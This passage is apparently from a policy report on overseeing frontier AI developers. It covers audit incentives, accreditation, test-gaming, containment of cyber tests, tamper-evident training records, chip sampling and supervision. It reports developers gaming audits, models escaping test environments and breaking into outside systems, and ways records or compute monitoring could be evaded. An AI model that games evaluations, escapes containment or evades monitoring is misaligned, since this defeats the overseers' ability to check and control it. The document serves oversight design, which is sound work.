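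Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits at the two lower levels are better at detecting mistakes than deliberate deception. These audits are feasible soonest, but a public inspectorate most needs help catching companies that break the rules because they profit from it. Lower-level audits can still be useful, because many failures probably come from haste or carelessness, and because forging evidence is harder and riskier than omitting a test.

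The proposal requires money from a source other than the audited company only at AAL-3 and above. At the lower levels, where most audits would take place for now, the company could pay its auditors. Those auditors would face rules on disclosure and, at AAL-2, on how much they earn from one client.

The supply of auditors also limits the higher levels. Brundage and colleagues say there would be too few if every frontier developer asked for an audit at those levels. They think broad coverage at the lower levels is probably achievable if audit firms work together. An accounting firm could lead the audit and interview managers, while specialists in biology or model testing work as subcontractors. The lead firm would have to take responsibility for the whole result, or each participant could blame another for a missed violation.

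Universities are one promising source of recruits in their plan. Graduate students and professors already have many of the technical skills, and some would welcome the extra income. They would need training in auditing, and people without accreditation could do technical analysis under supervision. How quickly this could work is uncertain, because good machine-learning students may have no experience questioning reluctant executives.

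Brundage and colleagues warn that if a law requires more audits than competent people can perform, some firms will produce low-quality ones. They propose public reports, at least quarterly, on how much audit capacity exists and how good it is. The EU's Code of Practice requires independent evaluation at least to the extent that a developer can find qualified assessors. This is sensible during a shortage, but a developer could make little effort to find them.

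### Why paying only for violations fails

A government could try to make private auditors stricter by paying them for every violation they catch. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game-theory model to show how this can fail. In the model, the government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire a licensed private regulator. Unlike an ordinary auditor, such a regulator might also be able to impose fines or revoke licences.

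Each private regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests. A good regulator has higher costs and catches 60 per cent of unsafe companies in the main example, while a poor one catches none. The companies see which kind of regulator they have and then decide how safe to be. Some are always safe, some never are, and others are safe only when they face a good regulator.

Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay regulators. A "bounty" rewards a regulator only for the unsafe companies it catches. Under a "vigilant" incentive, the government pays every regulator but takes the money back from those that miss an unsafe company. Suppose being a good regulator costs an extra $1 million and the payment is $1.2 million, the same proportion as in the model's example. The regulators then earn the following amounts.

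| What the companies do | Bounty: good regulator | Bounty: poor regulator | Vigilant: good regulator | Vigilant: poor regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −$1 million | $0 | $0.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Never act safely | −$0.28 million | $0 | −$0.57 million | $0 |
| Act safely only under a good regulator | −$1 million | $0 | $0.2 million | $0 |

With a bounty, the poor regulator does better in every row. A bounty of more than about $1.7 million would make good tests profitable as long as companies remained unsafe. But once companies notice the good tests, they start behaving safely, and the regulator has nothing left to catch. It then loses its $1 million however large the bounty is, so it stops investing. When companies notice that, they go back to behaving unsafely.

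The vigilant incentive pays the good regulator for deterring violations. In the third row, the good regulator earns $0.2 million, while the poor one has to return its payment. If poor regulators never catch anyone, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being a good regulator.

This incentive also has weaknesses. In the first row, where companies would be safe anyway, the poor regulator keeps its payment and saves the cost of good tests. Regulators can then become complacent and give unsafe companies a chance to return. In the second row, a good regulator loses money because it keeps its payment only if it catches both competing companies, which happens 36 per cent of the time. A payment above about $2.8 million would prevent this loss, but Bova and colleagues warn that generous payments also encourage regulators to slow down companies when the risk is low.

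These results come from a model, and nobody has tried either incentive on AI auditors. The simulations use 50 regulators and 50 companies that gradually copy whoever is most successful. Frontier AI has far fewer companies, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that large ones may plan ahead more than their model assumes. The warning about bounties probably still applies despite these differences, because a company that plans ahead would notice even sooner whether its auditor was competent.

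The model's most demanding assumption is that the government finds out when a private regulator has missed something. The paper acknowledges that its proposal needs a government able to monitor AI companies. If officials recheck only one audit in five, a poor auditor usually keeps its $1.2 million. Even if every recheck exposes poor work, the auditor would have to lose another $3.8 million when caught before good work became the better choice. A fine or the loss of an accreditation worth several years' profits could impose that penalty.

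### Who audits the auditors?

Accreditation is the simplest check on auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further certificates for specialties such as biosecurity. This would keep out firms that don't understand what they are auditing, but it would do little to stop a competent firm from softening its reports to keep a client, unless someone inspects the firm's work afterwards and can withdraw its accreditation.

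The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after scandals at the energy company Enron and elsewhere. The board sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI, with salaries above government levels and standards that the government must approve. It could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access and check whether the two reach the same conclusion.

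Whoever controls such a body would have considerable power over developers. A government that controlled it alone could refuse to accredit evaluators because of their ideological leanings. Eastland reports that such leanings had made Trump's officials distrust many evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose letting several governments appoint and remove board members, and giving people from outside the AI and auditing industries significant representation. Neither measure guarantees independence, and agreement among several governments could take years. Brundage and colleagues admit that conflicts of interest have continued in financial auditing since the reforms that created the American board.

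Legal liability can make auditors more careful, but it can also deter them from taking the work. An auditor who earns $1 million from Larkfield could face claims for billions if the model causes a disaster. Larkfield could also sue over a critical report that made its share price fall. The auditor might reasonably refuse the most dangerous models, which most need an independent check. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. They want this protection to be narrow, because otherwise a victim might be unable to hold either the developer or the auditor liable.

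Rotating auditors would weaken the tie between an auditor and its client, but a new auditor needs months to learn how Larkfield works. Rotation also conflicts with AAL-3, which relies on a lead auditor who stays for several years. A non-renewable term of perhaps three years would be a reasonable compromise, because the auditor would have time to learn and could gain nothing by pleasing Larkfield in the final year. With only four qualified firms, however, each might expect Larkfield to hire it again before long.

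Another common safeguard is to cap the fees an auditor earns from any one client, typically at 10 or 15 per cent of its total fees. An audit firm that worked only for frontier developers, at equal fees, would need at least seven clients under a 15 per cent cap and ten under a 10 per cent cap. If there are only ten developers, one firm would have to audit most or all of them. A large accounting firm could easily meet the cap through its other business, but a small group of AI specialists could not. Brundage and colleagues accept that the cap may have to be higher for AI, which makes central payment more attractive.

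Repeat audits by officials are probably the most valuable of these checks. After the auditors submit their reports, the regulator could choose two of ten audits at random and examine one claim in each, so no auditor would know in advance whether its work on the biology tests would be checked. Each repeat check might still take a dozen specialists, so with private auditors the government needs fewer people but still needs technical experts.

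### Auditors who want rules for auditors

The White House accord of September 2026 includes none of these checks, and some audit firms have complained. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. One might even hire the firm that designed the controls under review, because the accord doesn't say how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor's commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), also calls for rules.

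Both commentators have a commercial interest. Desai's article discloses that she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Minimum qualifications could bring work to firms like hers and exclude cheaper competitors. Federal News Network's summary of the other commentary says that a credible market protects good auditors from being undercut.

Their criticism of the accord is still correct. The interest matters more in writing the missing rules. If the rules required many years' experience in corporate assurance, they would favour established firms over non-profits that know more about AI models. Desai avoids the crudest version of this by saying that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals automatically qualify to assess every part of an AI system. She also asks for independent review of auditors' work, which would impose costs on her own company.

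One argument for keeping the accord short is that a framework that prescribed every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. That is a good reason not to fix a list of biology questions for several years, but a rule that auditors may not review controls they designed would make as much sense for next year's models as for this year's. The signatories could also adopt some rules without waiting for a government. Larkfield, for example, could publish its auditor's name, the fee, any earlier work the auditor had done for it, and what the audit left out.

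### A small agency with private inspectors

A proposal for American chip exports shows how a small agency might use private auditors. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, makes about 1,500 checks a year on how buyers use controlled goods, but exporters ship millions of such items. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes that importers of certain goods, such as AI chips, hire an auditor accredited by the bureau. The auditor would visit data centres, count the servers and inspect a few at random to check that nobody had moved the chips to an illegal location.

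According to Grunewald, about 70 visits a month per million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. The visits would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 each. The bureau would need between 6 and 14 staff to run the programme, a figure Grunewald describes as highly uncertain. These are all estimates for a scheme that doesn't exist yet.

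The most useful feature for AI safety is that the bureau would approve each auditor's plan in advance and could penalise an auditor who didn't carry it out. The plan for auditing Larkfield might require the auditor to rerun 20 biology tests, interview six managers and reconcile the computing records for one training run. Officials could check whether the auditor had done these things without judging the model themselves, though they would still need experts to recognise a weak plan.

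The bureau would also have leverage over importers, because those without an approved auditor might lose access to the chips. An AI regulator could make an audit a condition of release. If it lacks that power, the government could at least refuse to buy unaudited models, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for areas such as health and defence.

The comparison has two limits. First, a server is either in the data centre or not, but a safeguard can be partly effective, which helps explain why an AI audit costs much more. Second, the importer would hire the auditor, so the old conflict of interest would remain. The bureau's power to punish auditors would reduce this conflict, but paying auditors centrally would probably be safer for audits that depend on judgement.

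Stein and colleagues would give officials a larger role in auditing AI than this design does. They divide an audit into developing the tests, collecting evidence and judging it. In American aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence about security, and public bodies only oversee the auditors. Stein and colleagues recommend that officials take part directly in the most critical model tests, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Private firms could check governance and security, and run tests that only require querying the model. The public body could appoint these firms from a pool according to their expertise.

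Brundage and colleagues prefer a mostly private system under public oversight. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with new models, and that a private system avoids concentrating control over AI in one institution. Stein and colleagues base their view on how nine American auditing regimes divide the work, and did not measure which arrangements work best. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a government can recruit competent testers. If it can, there is a strong case for letting officials handle the most dangerous questions, since a mistake there could harm people who never chose the auditor or the model. An official audit without competent testers would be more independent than a private one but might miss more.

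### Companies adapt to the test

A developer that knows what its auditor measures can improve its score without reducing the risk. Larkfield could train its model to refuse the auditor's biology questions but still answer them when they are slightly reworded. More frequent audits would then raise scores, perhaps without improving safety. This danger exists with public inspectors too, but a private auditor that reuses the same test for every client makes it worse.

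Brundage and colleagues propose several defences. Auditors should choose their own methods and keep some tests private, and companies should promise not to look at the test questions or train on them without permission. Auditors can also add distinctive marker data to a test, which may later reveal whether a company trained its model on that test. Some testing should be open-ended so that skilled people can search for unexpected weaknesses. Auditors also need to check that the company sells the same version it gave them to test.

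Outsiders can't tell whether secret tests are any good, so the oversight body would need to see them, and another auditor with similar access should be able to repeat them. It would also help if auditors recorded in advance what they would measure and what would count as a failure, so that they couldn't adjust the standard after seeing Larkfield's results.

An audit should cause some adaptation. If Larkfield makes its filters harder to bypass because it expects auditors to attack them, its customers are safer even though it acted only to pass. The objection is strongest when a test measures the risk poorly, as a fixed list of questions does. It is weaker for an audit that covers many parts of the company and whose methods change from year to year.

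### Tests that cause harm

Outside tests can also cause the harm they are meant to prevent. In the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations that had not agreed to take part in testing. The models were taking misconfigured cybersecurity tests run with a contractor, Irregular, one of the specialist private evaluators that Brundage and colleagues name. More audits of hacking ability would create more opportunities for such errors and involve more companies that could make them.

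This is a serious objection to careless testing, but it applies only partly to private auditors. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face after escaping the company's own test environment, and a government team that made a similar mistake in a similar test could do the same harm. Without tests of hacking ability, a developer would know less about what its model could do after release, when many more people could misuse it. The better response is to treat testing a capable model as hazardous in itself.

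Before the real test, an auditor could run a harmless program that tries to reach the outside world from the test environment, and proceed only if it fails. Somebody who didn't build the environment should check it, and a person should watch its connections during the test and be able to stop the test at once. Accreditation could cover containment separately from the ability to judge a model's hacking skills, because an auditor who is excellent at judging those skills may be poor at containing the model.

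The contract should also settle who is responsible for the test environment. If Larkfield and the contractor each assume that the other has closed the internet connection, neither may check. The legal protection that Brundage and colleagues propose would exclude conduct that independently breaks the law, so it might not cover an auditor whose test invades a stranger's network. That gives auditors a good reason to test the containment first, though some may stop offering hacking tests altogether. A regulator that wants such tests to continue may have to provide a secure facility for private auditors to use.

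## Can training runs be recorded now and checked later?

A regulator with too few inspectors this year can still make developers keep records for inspectors to check in a few years. Larkfield would then have to consider that inspectors might read its 2027 records in 2030. In Lukyanov's model, a developer that isn't audited in a given period escapes any penalty for what it did then. With good records, inspectors could still check each release for as long as the records last and the law allows a penalty.

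The developer must be unable to rewrite the records before they are checked. The standard tool for this is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work out the file from the hash. Larkfield could send the regulator a hash of each day's records and keep the records themselves. In 2030 it would have to produce files that match the hashes. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes this division for AI data centres, with the inspecting side receiving only signed hashes and the developer storing the readable evidence, which contains business secrets and customer data.

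A matching hash proves that a file hasn't changed since Larkfield deposited the hash, but not that the file's contents were true. If somebody at Larkfield invents a test result before depositing the hash, the hash will still match. However, Larkfield would have to invent the result before knowing what inspectors will ask, and keep it consistent with all the other records.

### What to keep, and who should hold it

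| Record | What an inspector could check later | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing logs | Whether the declared training runs account for the work the chips did | Developer; the cloud provider keeps its own |
| Checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) | Whether the declared training really produced this model, and what the model could do | Developer |
| Training data, its order, the code and settings | Whether the developer used data it didn't declare | Developer |
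| Test questions, raw answers and scores | Whether the tests took place before release, and on which version | Developer and outside tester, separately |
| Safety decisions | Who approved the release, what they had read and who objected | Developer |

In each case the regulator would hold only hashes, which take up almost no space. Of the records Larkfield would keep, checkpoints take up the most. If its model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, one checkpoint takes up 2 terabytes and a thousand take up 2 petabytes. At $250 per terabyte a year, storing them would cost Larkfield $500,000 a year, or about seven minutes' revenue. Repeating part of the training also requires the optimiser's internal state, which could make the files several times larger, but the cost would still be small for a company of this size.

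Theft is a more serious problem, because every stored checkpoint is another copy of the model, and some date from before the company added safeguards. A government archive of every developer's checkpoints would be a very attractive target for thieves. Leaving the checkpoints with the developers, encrypted and offline, would be safer, as would keeping fewer of them. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking how scientists trained small models, needed 5 to 17 times less storage when it finalized the records after each pass through the training data instead of keeping every checkpoint until the end. Similarly, a regulator could choose a few checkpoints at random as soon as Larkfield has deposited their hashes, and let the company delete the rest.

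### Shavit's proposal: take a sample of the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, sets out a method for governments to find out whether anyone has used large numbers of AI chips for a training run that breaks the rules. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The method is meant for use within a country and between countries that don't trust each other.

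During training, each chip holds some of the model's weights in its memory. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's built-in software occasionally takes a snapshot of these weights and calculates a hash of it. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. Inspectors later pick chips at random and read their logs.

For each hash the inspectors find, Larkfield has to explain which training run it came from, using a training transcript that consists of the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The two sides use the transcript to repeat parts of the training on a computing cluster that both trust, so that Larkfield's secrets don't leave the cluster. If the results match, the inspectors know what the chip was working on and can check whether the rules allowed it. If Larkfield can't explain a hash, the chip has done work that the company hasn't declared. Governments would also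 track chips from the factory onwards, because inspectors can't select a chip for inspection if they don't know it exists.

Inspectors can read a small share of the chips and still have a good chance of finding evidence. Suppose Larkfield owns 100,000 chips and uses 2,000 of them for a hidden run, and half of these save a hash during the run. Then 1,000 chips, or 1 per cent, hold evidence. A randomly chosen chip has a 99 per cent chance of holding none, and the chance that n chips all hold none is 0.99ⁿ. To have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding evidence, inspectors need

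1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

so they have to check 299 chips. If Larkfield owned a million chips and 1 per cent held evidence, 299 would still be enough.

| Share of chips that hold evidence | Checks for a 95% chance of finding it | Checks for a 9.4% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 |
| 1% | 299 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99 |

The last column uses the chance of detection that deterred Larkfield in the earlier example, where it stood to gain $300 million and lose $3.2 billion. If a hidden training run involved the same amounts, ten random checks would be enough to deter Larkfield. A regulator that only wants to deter a company therefore needs far fewer checks than one that wants to be nearly certain of detecting a hidden run. Ten would be too few if the run were worth several billion dollars to Larkfield, or if inspectors often failed to prove what a hash meant.

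The arithmetic of random sampling applies to any records that a developer can no longer change. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if 0.1 per cent of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one. Random checking also suits an office that is short of experts, because technicians could read the logs and call a specialist only when they cannot explain a hash.

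Shavit wants inspectors to check training runs before they end, when the scheme would work best. Once a run is over, the company can copy the weights without anyone noticing. A regulator that puts off its checks for years loses the chance to act before that can happen.

The necessary chip software and the register don't exist yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware. Registers of chips could come fairly soon, but cryptographic proof of training and chips that reliably count their own operations still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that enough chips would have them 4 years after that. A rule that takes effect in 2027 would therefore have to rely on ordinary data-centre logs, which the developer's staff control.

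### Proving which data went into a model

Larkfield might try to explain a suspicious hash by inventing an innocent training run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested ways of detecting invented runs. They point out that a government that checked by repeating every training run in full would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined, so they propose several cheaper checks.

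The first proposal makes it hard to find a false dataset that fits the model. Normally a developer can choose the starting weights and the order of the training data. Under this proposal, a random number calculated from hashes of the data determines both. If the developer removes one document from the declared data, the whole order changes, and the saved checkpoints no longer match the new order.

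The second check relies on a model's tendency to memorize best the data it was trained on most recently. In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, memorization of each portion of data was strongest in the checkpoint saved right after training on it. If a checkpoint doesn't show this pattern, it probably wasn't trained on the declared data. Inspectors need only about 1 per cent of the data to see the pattern, and the new checks together use about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training. For a run that cost $500 million, the checks would cost about $6.5 million.

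If a stretch of training still looks suspicious, inspectors can repeat it and compare the weights, but they can't expect an exact match. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights because tiny variations in the calculations build up over millions of steps. Inspectors therefore have to repeat short stretches and accept results that are close enough, which leaves a dishonest developer a little room to cheat.

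Choi and colleagues tested models of up to a billion parameters (weights), and the memory effect was clearer in the larger ones. They don't claim that their methods are secure against every attack, and the checks can miss small amounts of undeclared data. The checks also don't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because that data is generated during training and nobody can fix its order in advance. This is a large gap, since frontier developers now use reinforcement learning heavily.

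### Reports from cloud providers

Records are harder to falsify when someone other than the developer keeps them. Companies that rent out chips already record which chips a customer used, for how long, and how they were connected, because they need it for billing. Ansari rates such records as usable now.

Suppose Larkfield declares a single training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but its cloud provider's bills show 50 million chip-hours. If each chip averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the chips could have done 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and Larkfield has to explain the other 2.2 × 10²⁵. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as failed runs, small experiments or answering customers' queries, but an official can find it with a spreadsheet and ask for the logs.

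The United States had rules of this kind until President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The order required providers to report very large computing clusters and any foreign customers who used their services to train large models. In Ansari's view, the order showed that such reporting is workable, but nobody had tested whether the reports were accurate when a customer wanted to mislead. Ansari adds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for training computation, with no independent technical way to check them.

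Cloud records don't cover a developer that trains in its own data centres, because it has no provider to report on it. A customer can also divide its work among several providers. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that newer training methods could let developers spread frontier-scale training over scattered hardware and so avoid rules designed for large, visible clusters. Checking later could help a little here, because inspectors could combine providers' records years afterwards if every provider had to keep its bills and identify customers in the same way.

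Electricity meters are another outside source, but a coarse one. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that a power meter can't by itself confirm that the declared computation took place.

### What exists at the end of 2026

Cloud billing is already in commercial use, but most of the other tools are small prototypes or designs. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a working platform that trains a model for an engineer and produces a signed record with hashes, which others can check later. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether a sensor on a chip's power supply can reveal undeclared training. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would hash all data entering and leaving a data centre, so that an auditor could later demand the originals.

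| Work | Stage | Tested on | Largest gap for frontier use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Proposal | Nothing yet | Chip software, register and trusted cluster |
| Choi and colleagues | Tested method | Language models of up to 1 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning |
| *AIBoMGen* | Working proof of concept | Image and tabular data | A developer that runs its own platform |
| *SciCheck* | Tested method | Models of up to 500,000 parameters | Cost |
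| Kimpson | Tested sensor | One chip, with a model of 168 million parameters | Many chips, and reliable reference recordings |
| Cankaya and colleagues | Design | Nothing yet | A device and a pilot |

*SciCheck* found that thoroughly checking a training run of a 300,000-parameter model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as repeating it. If that ratio held for a run that cost $500 million, the check would cost roughly $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion, so regulators would have to check samples instead. *OVIG* (2026) describes a sampling protocol for customers who pay someone else to train a model. The provider first deposits a commitment to its training record, and a committee then repeats randomly chosen parts of the training. The provider is paid only if every part passes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar service in which customers recompute recorded blocks of work inside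 secure hardware.

Kimpson's detector uses a simple measurement and was trained only on recordings of permitted work, such as answering queries. It caught all 188 periods of training that he had hidden among such work, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours. In two earlier experiments that he describes, detectors recognised training with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, but did much worse against some disguises that they hadn't been trained on.

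The weak point of Kimpson's method is the reference recording. If it leaves out some permitted work, the detector usually raises constant false alarms, which at least reveal the problem. But if a dishonest operator corrupts the recording, the detector can miss hidden training without raising any alarm. Someone therefore has to supervise the reference recording at the start, even if nobody checks the results for years. The raw signal also takes up about 35 gigabytes per chip per day at Kimpson's sampling rate, so a regulator would have to keep summaries or a sample.

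Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Cankaya says in a separate research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, that related devices for tapping the links between chips raise unresolved engineering questions. The device for data-centre traffic would make it hard to get the results of secret work out over the monitored wires, but it wouldn't prevent that work inside the data centre. It would also reduce customers' privacy, because the traffic includes their conversations with the model, which the developer would have to store for as long as an auditor might ask for them.

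Researchers have mostly designed these tools for treaties between rival states. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think states could eventually combine evidence from six largely independent sources: features built into chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They expect that the first three could be circumvented until much more research is done. Whistleblowing and interviews need the least preparation. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) study how states could check compliance with several possible agreements. IAPS, a research institute that contributed to the report, says the report's assumptions are deliberately pessimistic.

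A national regulator has an easier task than a treaty inspector because it can punish a company for lying, question its suppliers and protect its whistleblowers, and it doesn't have to outwit a foreign intelligence service. Imperfect records may therefore be good enough for a regulator long before they would satisfy a rival state, so it would be a mistake to wait for special chips before requiring developers to deposit hashes of the logs they already have.

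### What the records can settle

With good records, inspectors could find out roughly how much computing Larkfield used, whether the declared data and code produced the model, and whether any known chips were used for unexplained work. They could also find out that the biology tests finished on 3 March, that the version tested was the version released, and that two people objected. They would learn nothing about a secret data centre from the records of known ones. Baker and colleagues treat secret data centres as a separate problem.

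Records alone cannot show whether the decision to release the model was sound. Suppose they show that the model answered 62 per cent of the biology questions correctly and that three managers considered this acceptable. Inspectors can prove that the managers saw the number, but they still need a biologist and a standard to judge whether the managers were right. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that even if inspectors can prove a model scored below the limit set by a rule, somebody has to show separately that the limit makes the world safer.

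Three years after the decision, a reckless release will look reasonable if nothing has gone wrong, and a careful one may look reckless if there has been a disaster. If Larkfield had to record before each test what result would stop the release, inspectors could compare the decision with the company's own standard at the time, although the company could still set a lax one.

Saved checkpoints let inspectors test a model later, with better methods than they have today. In 2030, they might discover an ability in Larkfield's 2027 model that everyone had missed. This wouldn't prove that Larkfield had been negligent, since the better tests didn't exist in 2027. But if the company's engineers had found the ability and left it out of the safety report, inspectors could use the checkpoint and the test records together to expose the omission.

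### When does a later check deter?

In the earlier condition, Larkfield complies if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is at least as large as its gain. For a check t years after the release, the condition becomes

p × r × d × s × (F + L) / (1 + i)ᵗ ≥ G.

Here p is the chance that the regulator ever checks this release, r is the chance that the records survive and somebody can read them, and d is the chance that the check then finds the violation. As before, F is the fine, L is the other losses and G is the $300 million gain. The share of the fine and other losses that the company would still bear is s, and its yearly discount rate is i.

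The table shows the penalty for a check after three years, assuming that Larkfield is still solvent (s = 1) and that good records raise the detection rate to 90 per cent.

| What Larkfield takes into account | Loss it expects |
|---|---|
| Full fine and market restriction, paid at once | $3,200 million |
| The old model is off the market anyway, so only the fine is left | $1,200 million |
| It pays after three years and discounts the future at 15% a year | $789 million |
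| There is a 20% chance that the records are lost or unreadable | $631 million |
| There is a 50% chance that the regulator never gets the staff to check | $316 million |
| The check misses one violation in ten | $284 million |

The expected loss ends up slightly below $300 million, so Larkfield skips the tests. The largest drop comes from the market restriction. At one major release every 110 days, Larkfield would have released about ten newer models in three years, and a ban on the old one would hardly affect it. For the restriction to remain a threat, the law would have to let the regulator restrict the company's current models until the company has shown that they comply.

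If the fine depends on revenue in the year before the decision, and Larkfield's revenue grows by 15 per cent a year, the growth cancels out the discounting. The expected loss is then $432 million, so Larkfield runs the tests. The maximum fines in the American state laws are fixed, so they don't grow with revenue.

The regulator can also treat missing records as a violation with the same penalty. Losing records would then no longer help Larkfield, and its expected loss would rise from $284 million to $363 million even without growth. This would be harsh on an honest company whose storage fails, so the regulator could reserve the full penalty for companies that neither kept a second copy elsewhere nor reported that the records were lost when it happened.

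Training records need to last at least as long as the regulator can impose a fine. In the EU that period is five years, but requests for information can extend it to as many as ten. An office without testers could therefore send each developer a short question about every major release and keep the case open until it has hired some. Illinois requires developers to keep audit reports, but these cannot replace the underlying logs and checkpoints.

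The company may not survive until the check. A younger developer with $2 billion in revenue might go bankrupt or sell itself if its next model is late, so it has little reason to worry about a fine in 2030. The managers who skip the tests may also have left by then with their bonuses. A government could ask for a deposit at release and return it after the check, or require the company to withhold part of the managers' pay until then. Either would make the penalty harder to escape, though a large deposit could keep small competitors out of the market.

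Inspectors also have to be able to use the records later. Choi and colleagues note that inspectors need hardware that can reproduce the training, which is already a problem when a developer uses unusual or proprietary chips. After five years, the chips may have been scrapped and the engineers who understood how the runs were labeled may have left. The regulator could guard against this by asking each developer once a year to open one randomly chosen record and repeat a short stretch of training. Such a trial needs only a few people, and it would show developers that the regulator can use the records it requires.

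None of these measures helps if the damage is irreversible. If somebody uses Larkfield's model to start an epidemic in 2028, inspectors may prove in 2030 that the company skipped its tests, but a fine won't undo the harm. The threat of a later check also doesn't prevent honest mistakes. If Larkfield's managers sincerely believe that the model is safe, the threat gives them no reason to hold it back, and only somebody who examines the model before release can correct them.

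The threat is also weak against a company that expects to win the race before the check. Suppose Larkfield thinks an early release gives it a 30 per cent chance of a lead worth $20 billion. That chance is worth $6 billion on average, several times the largest possible fine. If Larkfield wins, half the economy may depend on its models, and a government might not dare to punish it. If it loses badly, it may be unable to pay. The fine therefore matters mainly if Larkfield neither wins nor loses badly, and a company gambling on victory won't think much about that case.

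For the most dangerous models, the regulator could at least require developers to submit the hash of a signed test report before release. A clerk can confirm in a few minutes that the hash has arrived, but can't tell whether the tests were any good. Still, the developer would have to either run the tests or forge a report and risk being caught if someone later opened it.

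## What would it take to build a permanent public inspectorate?

Stored records and private audits reduce the number of officials a government needs, but some officials must still read the records, recheck the auditors' work and decide what to do when a developer gives a bad answer. A permanent inspectorate for 12 developers might need about 60 specialists, on the assumptions set out below. That is more than the EU's AI Office has for safety but fewer than the technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, so a rich country could probably hire that many, though getting them to act on what they find may be harder.

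### Officials who know one company

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the dangers of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could work. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The first is the hardest to establish, because governments have hardly tried the alternatives. Illinois's yearly audits, for example, don't start until 2028.

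Under this approach, the law would allow a company to train a model above some threshold of computing power only if it submitted to supervision. Larkfield would send its supervisors regular reports on its activities, safety measures and test results. The supervisors could ask for more information and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might do little except pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to the model or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence.

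Suppose the biology results are missing from Larkfield's reports three weeks before a release. A supervisor who has read these reports all year will probably notice, and can ask the manager responsible the same day. She doesn't need to open a case, and she can drop the matter if the explanation is good. Wills expects companies to cooperate because openness earns them lighter oversight. The drawback for Larkfield is that it may not know in advance what will satisfy her.

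Supervision also prevents the long gaps in contact that weaken the threat of inspection in Lukyanov's model, because Larkfield sees its supervisors every week. But Larkfield will also learn within months whether they are good at their jobs.

### What resident inspectors and bank supervisors have caught and missed

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, usually at least two. They have offices on the site, watch tests and repairs, and can walk into the control room at any hour. Specialists visit to cover subjects the residents don't know well. In 2010 the commission faulted Fort Calhoun, a plant in Nebraska, for inadequate flood protection. The owner disputed the finding but strengthened the plant's defences, and the Missouri River flooded the site in June 2011.

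Resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio missed a much more dangerous problem. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The inspectors had known about acid deposits and clogged filters but hadn't understood what they meant, and the company had misled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about its own checks of the lid. Even inspectors stationed on site depend on what the company tells them and need to know which small anomalies matter.

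American bank supervisors spend most of their time reading the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports that large banks send them. They also meet regularly with managers and ask them how they decided to accept a particular risk. Their main task is to judge whether the bank manages its risks properly, and they examine the underlying data only on important questions or when they distrust an answer. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies.

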